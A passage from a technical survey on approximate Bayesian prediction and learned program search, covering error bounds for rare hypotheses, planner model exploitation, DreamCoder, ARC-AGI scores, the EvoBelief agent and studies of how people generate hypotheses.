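1. Take a hypothesis that prints ten particular bits, say 1011001110, and then zeros forever. Suppose the mixture gives these ten bits a probability of 1/1,024.
2. Copy the ideal predictor, but change its next ten predictions after this prefix. As long as zeros keep arriving, the copy gives 0 and 1 equal probability.
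3. Work out the cost in training. An even split adds at most 1 bit of expected log loss to a prediction. Only one training sequence in 1,024 begins with the prefix, so ten spoiled predictions add at most 10/1,024, just under 0.01 bits.
4. Work out the cost when the hypothesis is true. The prefix now appears with certainty, so the learner makes all ten spoiled predictions. Each adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of 5.

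If the prefix has probability q, a gap of η allows about η/q spoiled predictions. If q is 2^−30, a gap of 0.01 bits allows more than ten million.

The construction works best when the prefix is about as improbable as the hypothesis. To find such prefixes, Li and Teng consider strings that consist of m ones, a zero and m arbitrary bits, such as 1110101 for m = 3. The leading ones give the string's length, so the hypothesis needs no extra bits to specify it. There are 2^m such strings but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one string y has no program that short. The mixture gives y a probability of at most a constant times 2^−K(y), and the hypothesis that prints y followed by zeros is only slightly more complex than y. Because m can be any positive integer, there are infinitely many hypotheses on which an approximate predictor can have an error of order η · 2^K.

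### Errors that disappear in the average

When the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, the expected excess squared error is at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 for a gap of 0.01 bits. The example above is consistent with this limit, since an error of 5 on one sequence in 1,024 adds about 0.005 to the average.

The proof uses the fact that the mixture's prediction is always the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. The mean squared distance from a set of values to any point equals the variance of the values plus the squared distance from their average to that point. Summed over the sequence, the variance is the ideal predictor's error, and the squared distance is the additional error from approximation.

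The same predictor cannot have the worst-case loss on every hypothesis. If spoiled predictions on one hypothesis account for the whole gap, the predictor must be close to ideal on the rest. Averaging the worst-case bound ignores this, so it would not give the result above. Each hypothesis would contribute w × η/w = η, and the sum over infinitely many hypotheses would be infinite.

A benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as the training data may therefore miss large errors on rare tasks. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can have excellent average scores and still fail in unusual cases. Their theorems show that such scores and failures can occur together, but not that this explains any particular model's failures.

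### Why the worst case is not a forecast

The construction uses a predictor designed to fail on a chosen hypothesis, whereas ordinary training is not designed to produce such failures. The total error is also limited by the length of the data, since squared error is at most 2 per symbol, or 512 over a sequence of 256 symbols. With a gap of 0.01 bits, the worst-case bound passes 512 for hypotheses of about 16 bits, so for longer ones the theorem does not determine whether the network predicts well or is useless.

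Approximation errors can make predictions better or worse than the exact Bayesian mixture's. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on artificial data for which they could calculate that mixture. In one experiment, every training sequence came from a coin that landed heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. They then tested the transformer on a coin with probability 0.4, which had no weight in the training prior, so Li and Teng's theorem gives no guarantee. After 256 tosses, the mixture's expected log loss on the next toss was 0.151 bits higher than that of a predictor given the true probability, while the transformer's was 0.130 bits higher. When the probability instead changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the transformer did slightly worse than the mixture, at 0.60 bits against 0.57.

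Network size also affects how well a model predicts rare data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes language models trained on ordinary text with a rare task mixed in. When the task made up about one part in four million of the data, larger models did better on it than smaller ones with the same loss on ordinary text, and the smaller models' loss on the task stopped improving at different levels. When the task was at least ten times as common, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve. As the theorems imply, a model's average loss does not determine its loss on rare data, and these results show that the latter depends on the network.

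Li and Teng also consider training on a finite number of sequences. The expected average excess is at most the error from the network's limited capacity and imperfect optimisation, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all 256-bit sequences are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^−256, and the bound is useful only with more than 10^150 training sequences.

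The bounds for infinite sequences also assume that the total gap stays below η forever. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proves that no computable predictor can meet this condition for a mixture that includes every computable sequence. As in Putnam's argument, one can build a computable sequence on which the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 5/8. If that sequence has weight w in the mixture, the gap over n symbols is at least 0.68 · w · n − 1, which grows without limit. For a predictor that takes 10,000 bits to describe, w may be around 2^−10,000, so this lower bound has no practical effect on sequences of realistic length.

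*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses Putnam's argument to show that a common defence of Solomonoff's theory does not automatically extend to predictors that a computer can run. Defenders often answer doubts about the choice of universal machine by pointing out that the resulting priors almost surely converge to the same predictions. Two computable approximations need not converge, because each may give zero probability to a sequence to which the other gives positive probability.

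### Changing the prior and choosing training data

People rarely use a predictor on tasks in exactly the proportions of its training data. Suppose that, in use, no hypothesis has more than C times its weight in training. Li and Teng prove that the average squared error exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the new prior by at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(C · η))²,

which is of order log C + C · η. The log C part is the cost of training with the wrong prior, which even an exact mixture may have to pay. The other part is the approximation gap multiplied by C. If C is 1, the result is the average-case bound. If all the new weight is on a single K-bit hypothesis, C is about 2^K and the worst-case bound returns.

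Between these extremes, the theorem can give useful guarantees for families of rare hypotheses. Suppose a family contains 2^20 hypotheses of 30 bits each. Each has a weight of about 2^−30, so together they account for about 2^−10 of the training data, and C is about 1,024 for a predictor used only on this family. With a gap of 0.01 bits, the bound on the average excess is about 28, while the bound for the worst single member is roughly 11 million.

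A developer can lower the bound further by drawing 10% of the training sequences directly from the family. C then falls to 10 and the bound to about 3, however rare the family was before. This supports deliberately adding real or synthetic examples of important tasks. The argument assumes that the gap stays the same after the change. Suwandi points out that a different mix of data may be harder to learn, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

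The same calculation applies to fine-tuning, where developers continue training a model on new tasks. If 90% of the fine-tuning data are new and the rest repeat the old data, the bound is about 0.2 for the new tasks and 3 for the old ones. An even split gives about 0.9 for both.

Changing the universal machine can increase the approximation gap much more. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, C can be as large as 4^c. A difference of 20 bits adds little to Solomonoff's error bound but can multiply the approximation gap by about a trillion.

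Developers can also change what training minimises. If they measure the gap separately for each category of task and keep each one small, the average guarantee for a category no longer depends on how common it is. The trained predictor does not need the category as an input. Alternatively, they can minimise the average square of the log loss on whole sequences, which penalises very bad predictions more heavily. This replaces the factor 2^K with 2^(K/2), which is still about 10^15 for a 100-bit hypothesis.

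### Rare actions in rare environments

An agent's actions affect which predictions it has to make. Suwandi considers an agent that learns a model of its environment while following a behaviour policy and later follows a different policy. The gap η is now the model's excess log loss in predicting percepts over a training episode.

Let κ be the largest factor by which the new policy makes any situation more common, where a situation is a history together with the next action. If the behaviour policy tries an action in one episode out of 100 and the new policy always takes it, κ is 100. For a true environment of K bits, the model's total squared error under the new policy is at most

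2 ln 2 · (K + κ · η · 2^K).

For a 10-bit environment and a gap of 0.01 bits, a κ of 100 raises the η term from about 10 to about 1,000. Suwandi extends the rare-prefix construction and shows that the two kinds of rarity can multiply. With one universal mixture and one fixed pair of policies, infinitely many computable environments allow an error of order κ · η · 2^K if the episodes are long enough. The problem remains even if the models must be computable, although Suwandi's proof uses a different model for each environment and doesn't limit the model's running time.

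In other cases the factors do not multiply. The exact factor for a given prediction is the change in the situation's frequency due to the new policy, times the ratio of the true environment's current probability to its prior probability. If the agent's observations have not yet favoured any environment, this ratio is 1 and only the rarity of the action matters. This happens when every environment gives the same probability to each history the agent can encounter before the predictions in question. If observations have raised the true environment's probability from 1/1,024 to 1/4, the ratio is 256.

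The evidence can still cause trouble when it arrives after the rare action. Suppose an environment has a prior weight of 1/1,000, and the behaviour policy takes some action in 1% of episodes. The new policy always takes that action, and the next observation identifies the environment. If the agent must then make another prediction, it does so in a situation that occurred in only one in 100,000 training episodes. If the episode ends with the identifying observation, the agent makes no further prediction, and the factor is 100 instead of 100,000.

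### Planning with an optimistic model

A planner makes matters worse because it compares many actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the model greatly overestimates the reward from a rarely tried action, the planner tends to choose that action. This problem is usually called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the name to work published in 2018 and later, though the idea is older.

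In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses a sequence of binary actions. The sequence of all zeros has an expected reward of 0.25, but the model predicts 0.75. The model correctly predicts an expected reward of 0.5 for every other sequence. With 20 actions, random behaviour produces the all-zero sequence about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the gap. The planner still chooses that sequence every time and loses half the reward it could have earned. The environment is not rare here, and the harmful sequence has a very short description.

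Underestimating an action's value can also lead to poor choices. Suppose the behaviour policy always takes a safe action worth 0.5, and the model assigns 0.1 to an untried action that is really worth 0.9. The gap can still be zero, but the planner never tries the better action.

Suwandi's bound for planning allows for such untried actions. Suppose rewards over an episode lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the chance that a policy leads to a situation more than c times as common under that policy as in training. The model's estimate of the policy's value is then off by at most

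δ + √(0.35 · c · η).

For δ = 0.02, c = 100 and a gap of 0.0001 bits, this is about 0.08. The planner's loss is at most the sum of the bounds for the policy it chose and for the best policy available. Both policies' values are averages over the mixture, so a small loss does not guarantee good results in every environment.

The agent has to vary its actions during training, preferably by following whole policies, because more training tasks do not help if it behaves the same way in all of them. If it follows a given policy from start to finish in a share γ of training episodes, κ for that policy is at most 1/γ. In the 20-action example, choosing the all-zero sequence in 1% of episodes reduces κ for that sequence from about a million to at most 100. But an agent cannot spend 1% of its episodes on each of a million sequences, so someone has to decide which ones to try.

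Broader training data can help a learned model plan without making its predictions accurate. *pico-WAM* (2026) reports that training on the results of alternative actions raised a planner's coverage, the main performance measure, from 43.8% to 78.4%. Predictions for the chosen plans were still far too optimistic, with an average of 10.9 pixels of progress predicted, compared with 1.2 achieved.

A planner's optimism can also come from outside its search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that use different search methods. All of them overestimated their returns by similar amounts, about 2.1 to 2.2 at the shortest planning horizon, and there was no evidence that a gradient-based method exploited the model more than random sampling did. Some optimism was expected before any search, because training had deliberately fitted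 the model's value estimates to the upper part of the range of outcomes.

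## Program search guided by learned proposals

When a trained network makes predictions directly, its errors on rare hypotheses affect those predictions. A network can instead propose explicit programs, which a computer runs and checks against the data. A bad proposal then only wastes time, provided the check is reliable. The search time depends on the proposal distribution, which is the probability that the system proposes each hypothesis, given the data and what it has learned before. Sunehag and Hutter's suggestion rule is an idealized proposal distribution that no program can compute exactly. Practical systems learn their proposal distributions from earlier problems.

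### The expected number of tries

Let q be the probability that any one proposal is the right hypothesis. If the proposals are independent, the system finds it after 1/q tries on average. The chance of success is about 63% within 1/q tries and 95% within 3/q.

Guessing the bits of the 100-bit program at random gives q = 2^−100, which is also the fraction of its time that Levin search spends on the program. If learning raises q to 2^−20, the average number of tries falls from about 10^30 to about a million, as if only 20 of the 100 bits had to be guessed.

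A guided try usually takes longer than a blind one. If a large network takes one second to write each proposal, a million proposals take 12 days, whereas blindly enumerating all 100-bit programs at a billion a second takes 4 × 10^13 years. But enumerating all 30-bit programs at that rate takes only about a second, so the network could hardly be faster even if its first proposal were right.

A proposed program may also run for a very long time. Achille and Soatto (2025) show in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that drawing programs at random and running each to the end can take infinitely long on average, even if an oracle first removes the programs that never halt. This is because infinitely many programs have running times inversely proportional to their probabilities, so each adds the same amount to the average. Stopping each program after t steps avoids this problem. If a proposal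 has probability F of succeeding within that limit, the search takes about t/F steps on average. With a limit of 1,000 steps and one success in a million proposals, that is a billion steps.

When there are few examples, wrong programs may fit them too. Suppose the right program is proposed with probability 2^−20, and wrong programs that fit the examples have a total probability of 2^−17. The first program that fits is then right only one time in nine. More examples would rule out some of the wrong programs, and better proposals would include fewer of them.

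### What makes the right proposal more likely

Writing a program involves a series of choices. With 10 options at each of 20 choices, there are 10^20 possible programs. Suppose the system has saved useful parts from earlier programs, so that the solution takes only 5 choices but each has 30 options. The number of possible programs falls to about 24 million. If a network then uses the examples to narrow each choice to 3 likely options, only 243 remain.

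Feedback from failed attempts can help as much, as in the version of the password game that reveals how many bits are correct before the first error. Suppose a 20-bit program has five parts with 16 options each. If a test shows which parts are wrong, the system can change every wrong part at once and finish within 16 attempts instead of up to 2^20.

When q is close to zero, more computing power helps little. At q = 2^−100, a million tries have about a 10^−24 chance of success. If the network gives the right program a probability of exactly zero, the search never finds it. Making half of the proposals blind guesses prevents this. It keeps q at 2^−101 or above for the 100-bit program and at most doubles the length of a search that the network guides well. The search will then eventually succeed, but it may need around 2^101 tries, which is as infeasible as the 2^100 needed by blind guessing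 alone.

Learning can also fail to start, because a system that trains on its own solutions has no training data until it solves a problem. It therefore needs some problems that are easy enough to solve by nearly blind search.

### DreamCoder

The best-known system to learn both reusable parts and data-dependent guidance before language models took over the field was DreamCoder. As Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe it, the system starts with a small programming language and typically 100 to 200 tasks from one domain, each defined by a few examples. It then repeats a cycle of three phases:

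1. **Wake.** A network reads the examples for a task and gives probabilities to programs. DreamCoder tries programs in order, most probable first, and keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. **Abstraction.** DreamCoder rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms and looks for shared pieces. It adds a piece to its library if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
3. **Dreaming.** The network trains on tasks solved in the wake phase and, in equal measure, on new tasks that DreamCoder invents by running random programs built from the library.

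The rewriting matters because useful pieces are often hard to see in the original programs. One early solution doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number. The two programs looked quite different, but both apply a function to every element, an operation programmers call map. There were about 10^14 ways to rewrite each program within the limits Ellis and colleagues set. DreamCoder represented all of them in a data structure with a million nodes, which it computed in minutes.

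Each part in the library can build on earlier ones. On lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, then the nth largest. After six cycles it could sort a list with a program of five function calls, which it found in under 10 minutes. The same program has 32 function calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10^72 years to find it. That estimated search time is longer by a factor of at least 5 × 10^76, or about 255 bits.

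DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of 10 minutes per problem. With the competition's allowance of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4%. DreamCoder used one learned library for all the problems, whereas the competitor had a library written by hand for each. DreamCoder also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples, after constructing parts of vector algebra.

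DreamCoder usually took about a day to train on 20 to 100 processors. In the hardest case, it started with little more than the basic instructions of the 1959 language Lisp and needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming tasks.

Someone also had to choose the tasks. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) explain in the conference version of *DreamCoder* that the tasks must range from easy to hard and that the same parts must be useful throughout. If the easy tasks concern lists and the hard ones concern networks of nodes, the parts DreamCoder learns from the lists will not help with the networks, and q for the hard tasks will stay near zero however many cycles the system completes.

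### How far past data can speed up a search

Achille and Soatto give a general formula for the benefit of experience. Their setting is a universal solver, which can find a solution to any problem if a reliable check is available. Suppose the solver gives a solution h a probability of 2^−ℓ(h) before training and 2^−ℓ(h|D) after training on data D. Search time is inversely proportional to the probability, so

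speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)).

Going from 100 bits to 20 in the running example makes the search 2^80 times faster. The exponent is the number of bits of information that the data share with the solution. A hint in a prompt that supplies 10 relevant bits can likewise make a search about 1,000 times faster.

As Achille and Soatto acknowledge, this follows almost directly from how they define search time. It becomes more informative when combined with a limit on shared information. Suppose the past tasks and the new one are independent draws from the same process. The past tasks can then help only by revealing something about that process, so they cannot supply more bits than the process's own shortest description. If that description has 50 bits, no amount of data can make the search more than about 2^50 times faster. (The theorem is written as an equality, but the derivation establishes only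 this upper limit.)

This limit implies that past draws from Solomonoff's prior contain almost no information about the next one, because the prior has a short description even though it generates arbitrarily complicated programs. The chance that n past solutions share more than k bits with a new solution is at most a constant times n · 2^−k. For a million past solutions and 40 bits, this bound is about the constant divided by a million. Learned proposals are useful because real tasks reuse the same facts and methods far more often than random programs do.

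Natural language appears to have no fixed limit of this kind. By an empirical rule called Hilberg's law, the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text, each n tokens long, grows in proportion to n^β, with β around 0.8. Achille and Soatto assume a general version of the law and derive the logarithm of the speed-up for a solution of T tokens after training on n tokens, leaving out a constant factor:

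T^β − βT / n^(1−β).

For a solution of 10,000 tokens, 100,000 training tokens give about half of the greatest possible value, and a billion give about 92%. They note that 100,000 tokens might be realistic for fine-tuning but is a clear underestimate for training from scratch, partly because a network usually has to see a fact several times before identifying it as useful.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, which affects the limit in two ways. Data may contain information about a solution that no efficient learner can extract, as when the data include the output of a one-way function and the solution is its secret input. A real system can also gain from computing in advance, without new information. For example, training on invented tasks makes DreamCoder's searches faster, even though those tasks contain no information about the world beyond what is already in its library.

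Achille and Soatto also warn that success rates can be misleading. With a reliable check and unlimited computing power, a system can solve everything by brute force without learning anything. They call such a system a savant and recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation.

### Language models and the ARC-AGI puzzles

A language model can propose programs without a special library because it was trained on a lot of human code. The model reads the examples and writes a program, a computer runs it, and any mismatches go back into the prompt for the next attempt. The probability that the model writes a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a program with a total log loss of 20 bits comes up about once in a million samples. Other texts that do the same job also count towards q.

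The researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of tests in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles suit program search because a candidate program either reproduces all the example pairs or fails.

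The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes their early history in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations, and this approach dominated for another three years. In 2024 the best score on the hidden puzzles rose to 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples of the puzzle at hand, so the hypothesis is a set of weights instead of a readable program. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winning entry that year scored 24%.

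Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen achieved this score on hidden puzzles and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize for it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a good first-time human player needs divided by the number the system takes, squared and capped at 1. If the person needs 10 actions and the system takes 100, the system scores 1%. The formula heavily penalises trial and error in the game, but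 it does not count reasoning between actions. A system could consider a huge number of hypotheses between actions without lowering its score, so the cost of computing matters too.

The table compares blind and guided search on several problems.

| Problem | Blind search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | more than 10^72 years (estimate) | DreamCoder: under 10 minutes |
| Drawing pictures and building block towers | up to 400 million programs and 24 hours per task; at most 60% of tasks solved | DreamCoder: nearly 100% solved, after about a day of training |
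| ARC-AGI-1 contests | about 20%, with hand-written operations | 53.5%, with test-time training |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | no level after the first in a million random actions | GPT-6 Astra: a score of 62.7% for $26,000 |

The blind result for ARC-AGI-3 follows from the benchmark's design, because the developers required every level after the first to remain unsolved after a million random actions. People can solve most of the games in a few minutes. The ARC-AGI-1 row is a less direct comparison than the others, because the two contests were four years apart and the later systems had better hardware as well as better guidance.

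Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly after March 2026, when no leading model reached 1%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% in September. By December the best contest entry had reached 72.56%, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider-specific adapter.

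Part of the improvement came from letting models use their earlier attempts. The official set-up originally discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which the same model scored 38.3% after OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair, but not software built specifically for the test.

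### EvoBelief and experiments on proposed laws

The ARC-AGI-3 games reward an agent for reaching the goal, whether or not it has stated the rules correctly. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built an agent of the same name around a fixed language model. The agent keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and tests them. Each hypothesis has the form "under condition C, action A leads to outcome Y". The agent forms new hypotheses when an outcome contradicts its prediction, or when it lacks a fact that would change its next action.

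A new hypothesis can prompt an experiment, but the agent is not allowed to plan with it yet. Before an experiment, the agent specifies what each rival hypothesis predicts and which results would count against it. In most environments, a hypothesis becomes a usable rule only after it has succeeded with at least two sets of objects in at least two separate episodes. Later failures can narrow the rule's scope or remove it from use.

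The clearest test was Reactor Lab, part of a set of simulated science problems called DiscoveryWorld. A reactor starts only if the agent tunes it to within 2 Hz of a frequency that depends on some property of its crystal. The agent measures several crystals, fits candidate laws, and uses the surviving law to predict the frequency for a crystal it has not tried. In one task it arrived at

frequency = 105.00 × temperature + 95.96,

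predicted 1,966.05 Hz for a new crystal, and found that the reactor started at that setting. It then used the law to tune the target reactor.

| | Normal difficulty | Challenge difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12 | 12 |
| Candidate laws | 236 | 433 |
| Experiments | 48 | 48 |
| Candidates ruled out | 157 | 139 |
| Tasks with a law that passed the final test | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks completed | 10 | 7 |
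| Calls to language models | 2,744 | 4,988 |
| Calls by ReAct, a standard agent | 19,559 | 18,790 |

ReAct and the two other agents in the comparison completed none of the 24 tasks. EvoBelief needed only about 20 to 36 candidate laws per task because its search space was narrow. All the laws it confirmed were linear at normal difficulty and quadratic at challenge difficulty, and they came from ordinary code that fitted them to the measurements, not from the language model. The Reactor Lab results are therefore good evidence that testing hypotheses by experiment helps, but weak evidence that language models can propose unfamiliar laws.

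Five of the seven failures involved a radiation reading with random background noise, for which EvoBelief never confirmed a law. In the sixth, no candidate survived within the budget, and in the seventh, the agent confirmed a law but did not finish using it. Wang and colleagues also gave a version of the agent a law from earlier tasks and barred it from experimenting. In ten tasks, it named the right variable but never the right coefficients, and it completed none of the tasks. Past data could supply the form of the law, but the coefficients differed in each task and had to come from new measurements.

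In a second science problem, Plant Nutrients, the agent had to discover which soil settings make seeds grow. A first version found the hidden rule, or a table consistent with it, in all six trial tasks but completed none of them. In some cases it dropped a correct rule because nothing grew in soil that contained no seed. After Wang and colleagues fixed this and two other faults, the agent completed 9 of 12 new tasks at normal difficulty and 10 of 12 at challenge difficulty. The best competitor completed 6 and 9, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

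Experiments were also essential in MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms, keys and doors. The key that opens the door changes without warning after 20 episodes. EvoBelief succeeded in 79% of episodes, compared with 0.4% for a version that could not run experiments. But requiring independent confirmation before using a rule made almost no difference (69.6% against 68.3% in a separate test), probably because the world has no randomness, so a single success is already reliable.

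In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), the language model writes the hypotheses itself. The agent studies which crystal structures a fixed simulation favours and tries to explain the pattern. GPT-5.5 proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses per question, refined or merged them, and gave each a probability that only recorded evidence could change. It rejected some plausible textbook explanations after testing them, but every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi recognise that either the agent judged well or it did not test these hypotheses hard enough.

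They also cite an analysis of other agents' records, which found that the agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of cases and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter. If an agent ignores its failures, its value of q does not change.

### Familiar and unfamiliar hypotheses

A common objection to learned proposals is that they only repeat the training data, and some high scores may owe much to familiarity. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3, the model correctly translated numbers into the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt did not mention ARC or its colour code. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. It also believes that leading models have trained, intentionally or not, on enough similar puzzles to make the first two ARC tests much easier.

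Earlier models made a related mistake on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The models repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout and other classics, then acted on the wrong rules. In another game, Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one action rotates a container and another pours paint, but it never worked out how to combine them to reproduce the target picture.

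The improvement since then may also be uneven. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

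Other evidence rules out simple repetition as a full explanation. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 compared new games with existing ones and with each other, and treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Opus 5 still solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, and wrote its own equations for reflections. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem whose solution could not have been in its training data.

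*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that CompressARC, which looks for short descriptions of puzzles, scores 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. Its network has only 76,000 parameters, so it has little room to store other puzzles. When Wang and colleagues renamed every colour and room in MiniGrid, the EvoBelief agent still succeeded in 81% of episodes, so its rules did not depend on familiar names.

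These results are compatible if the model can propose new combinations of familiar parts but does so much less reliably as the combinations get stranger. If a hypothesis has five parts and the model proposes each with probability one half, q is 1/32. If the parts are equally familiar but the model proposes each with probability only 1% because the combination is strange, q is one in 10 billion. Achille and Soatto's formula implies that past data cannot speed up the search for a hypothesis that shares no information with them.

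A learner also has trouble recognising when it is in this position. If q is 2^−20, about a million tries will all fail 37% of the time, so that many failures are only weak evidence that q is lower. Ten million failures would be strong evidence, but the learner still couldn't tell whether q is 2^−25, in which case another year or so of computing at one proposal a second might be enough, or 2^−100.

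## How people come up with hypotheses

People also have to search without knowing how good their own proposals are, and they usually consider only a few hypotheses before settling on one. Johannes Kepler first assumed that the planets move in circles. He then tried and rejected an oval, and took another seven years to try an ellipse. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) uses this story to distinguish evaluating hypotheses from generating them. People often judge probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes when experimenters list all the possible hypotheses, but they make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves.

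### A chain of small changes

Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that people search with something like Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method in statistics. It keeps one hypothesis at a time and repeats four steps:

1. Make a random change to the current hypothesis to get a proposal.
2. Compare the probabilities of the two, given the data.
3. Move to the proposal if it is at least as probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio, for example one time in four if it is a quarter as probable.
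4. Count the hypothesis that is now current.

In the long run, each hypothesis's share of the counts equals its probability given the data. Suppose that A is four times as probable as B, and that the chain is as likely to propose a move from A to B as from B to A. It accepts every proposed move from B to A but only a quarter of those from A to B, so moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends four times as long at A as at B. The method needs only the ratio of two probabilities, not a sum over all hypotheses. Hill climbing, a simpler method, never accepts a less probable hypothesis, so it can get stuck at one that is more probable than its neighbours but less probable than a distant alternative.

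Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the method with eight diseases, which can occur in 256 combinations. To make the example simple enough to work by hand, suppose that a patient with fever, nausea and fatigue has exactly one disease. Their figures then give food poisoning a probability of 67.7%, a cold 11.7%, respiratory flu 11.1%, stomach flu 9.2%, gastroenteritis 0.3% and stomach cancer 0.02%. The exact probability of a gastrointestinal disease is 77%.

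The table shows two chains that receive the same proposals but start from different diseases. A chain moves if the random number is below its chance of moving, shown in brackets.

| Proposal | Random number | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | stomach cancer | food poisoning |
| cold | 0.60 | moves to cold (100%) | stays (17%) |
| respiratory flu | 0.35 | moves to respiratory flu (95%) | stays (16%) |
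| gastroenteritis | 0.50 | stays (3%) | stays (0.4%) |
| stomach flu | 0.90 | stays (83%) | stays (14%) |

Only one of the first chain's five counts is for a gastrointestinal disease, so its estimate is 20%. The second chain's estimate is 100%. Both estimates would approach 77% if the chains continued, but a person who stops after a few steps gives an answer that depends heavily on the starting point.

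Each proposal in the table could be any disease. Dasgupta and colleagues think it more likely that people's next idea resembles their current one, which would help explain anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guess what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed lower. A chain that starts at 10 and moves in small steps would also stop too low.

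### Which examples a question names

To test the idea, Dasgupta and colleagues asked 59 people online to imagine a friend looking at a scene. The friend named one object, such as a table, and participants had 20 seconds to estimate the probability that the scene also contained an object whose name begins with C. Some questions gave no examples of such objects. Others included likely examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C") or unlikely ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe). The correct answer is the same for all three versions, but likely examples raised estimates and unlikely ones lowered them.

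The two chains in the table show how this could happen. Someone who starts from a chair already has a probable hypothesis that begins with C, so they reject most alternatives. Someone who starts from a cannon soon switches to another object, usually one that begins with a different letter. Without examples, people have to find the likely objects themselves and may stop before they have found them all.

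The lower estimates are the more informative result. If people simply retrieved hypotheses from memory, or drew each one independently, naming a cannon could only add an object beginning with C, so it should never lower the estimate. Another explanation for them is that unlikely examples distract people from likely ones, which is less precise about the process, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

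In a second experiment, with 180 people, the same examples followed different objects, so an example could be likely in one scene and unlikely in another. A crosswalk is likely near a road but not near a sink, and a coffee maker is likely near a sink but not near a road. Unlikely examples again lowered people's estimates, so the effect depends on the scene and not just on how common a word is. But likely examples did not raise the estimates this time.

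If the errors come from stopping early, they should grow when people have less time or attention. In two further experiments, participants either had five seconds to answer or had to remember three digits while answering. The model best fitted their answers at 170 steps with the shorter time limit and 110 with the digits, down from 230. However, the fitted number of unseen objects in the scene also fell, from 6 to 3 and 2 respectively, so fewer steps may not be the only reason the answers changed.

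The effects gave mixed support. Among people given five seconds, the effect of likely examples, but not unlikely ones, was larger in faster answers. Remembering digits strengthened only the effect of unlikely examples. The fitted model also drew its proposals evenly from all objects, so these experiments do not test whether people make small changes.

### Revising one causal model

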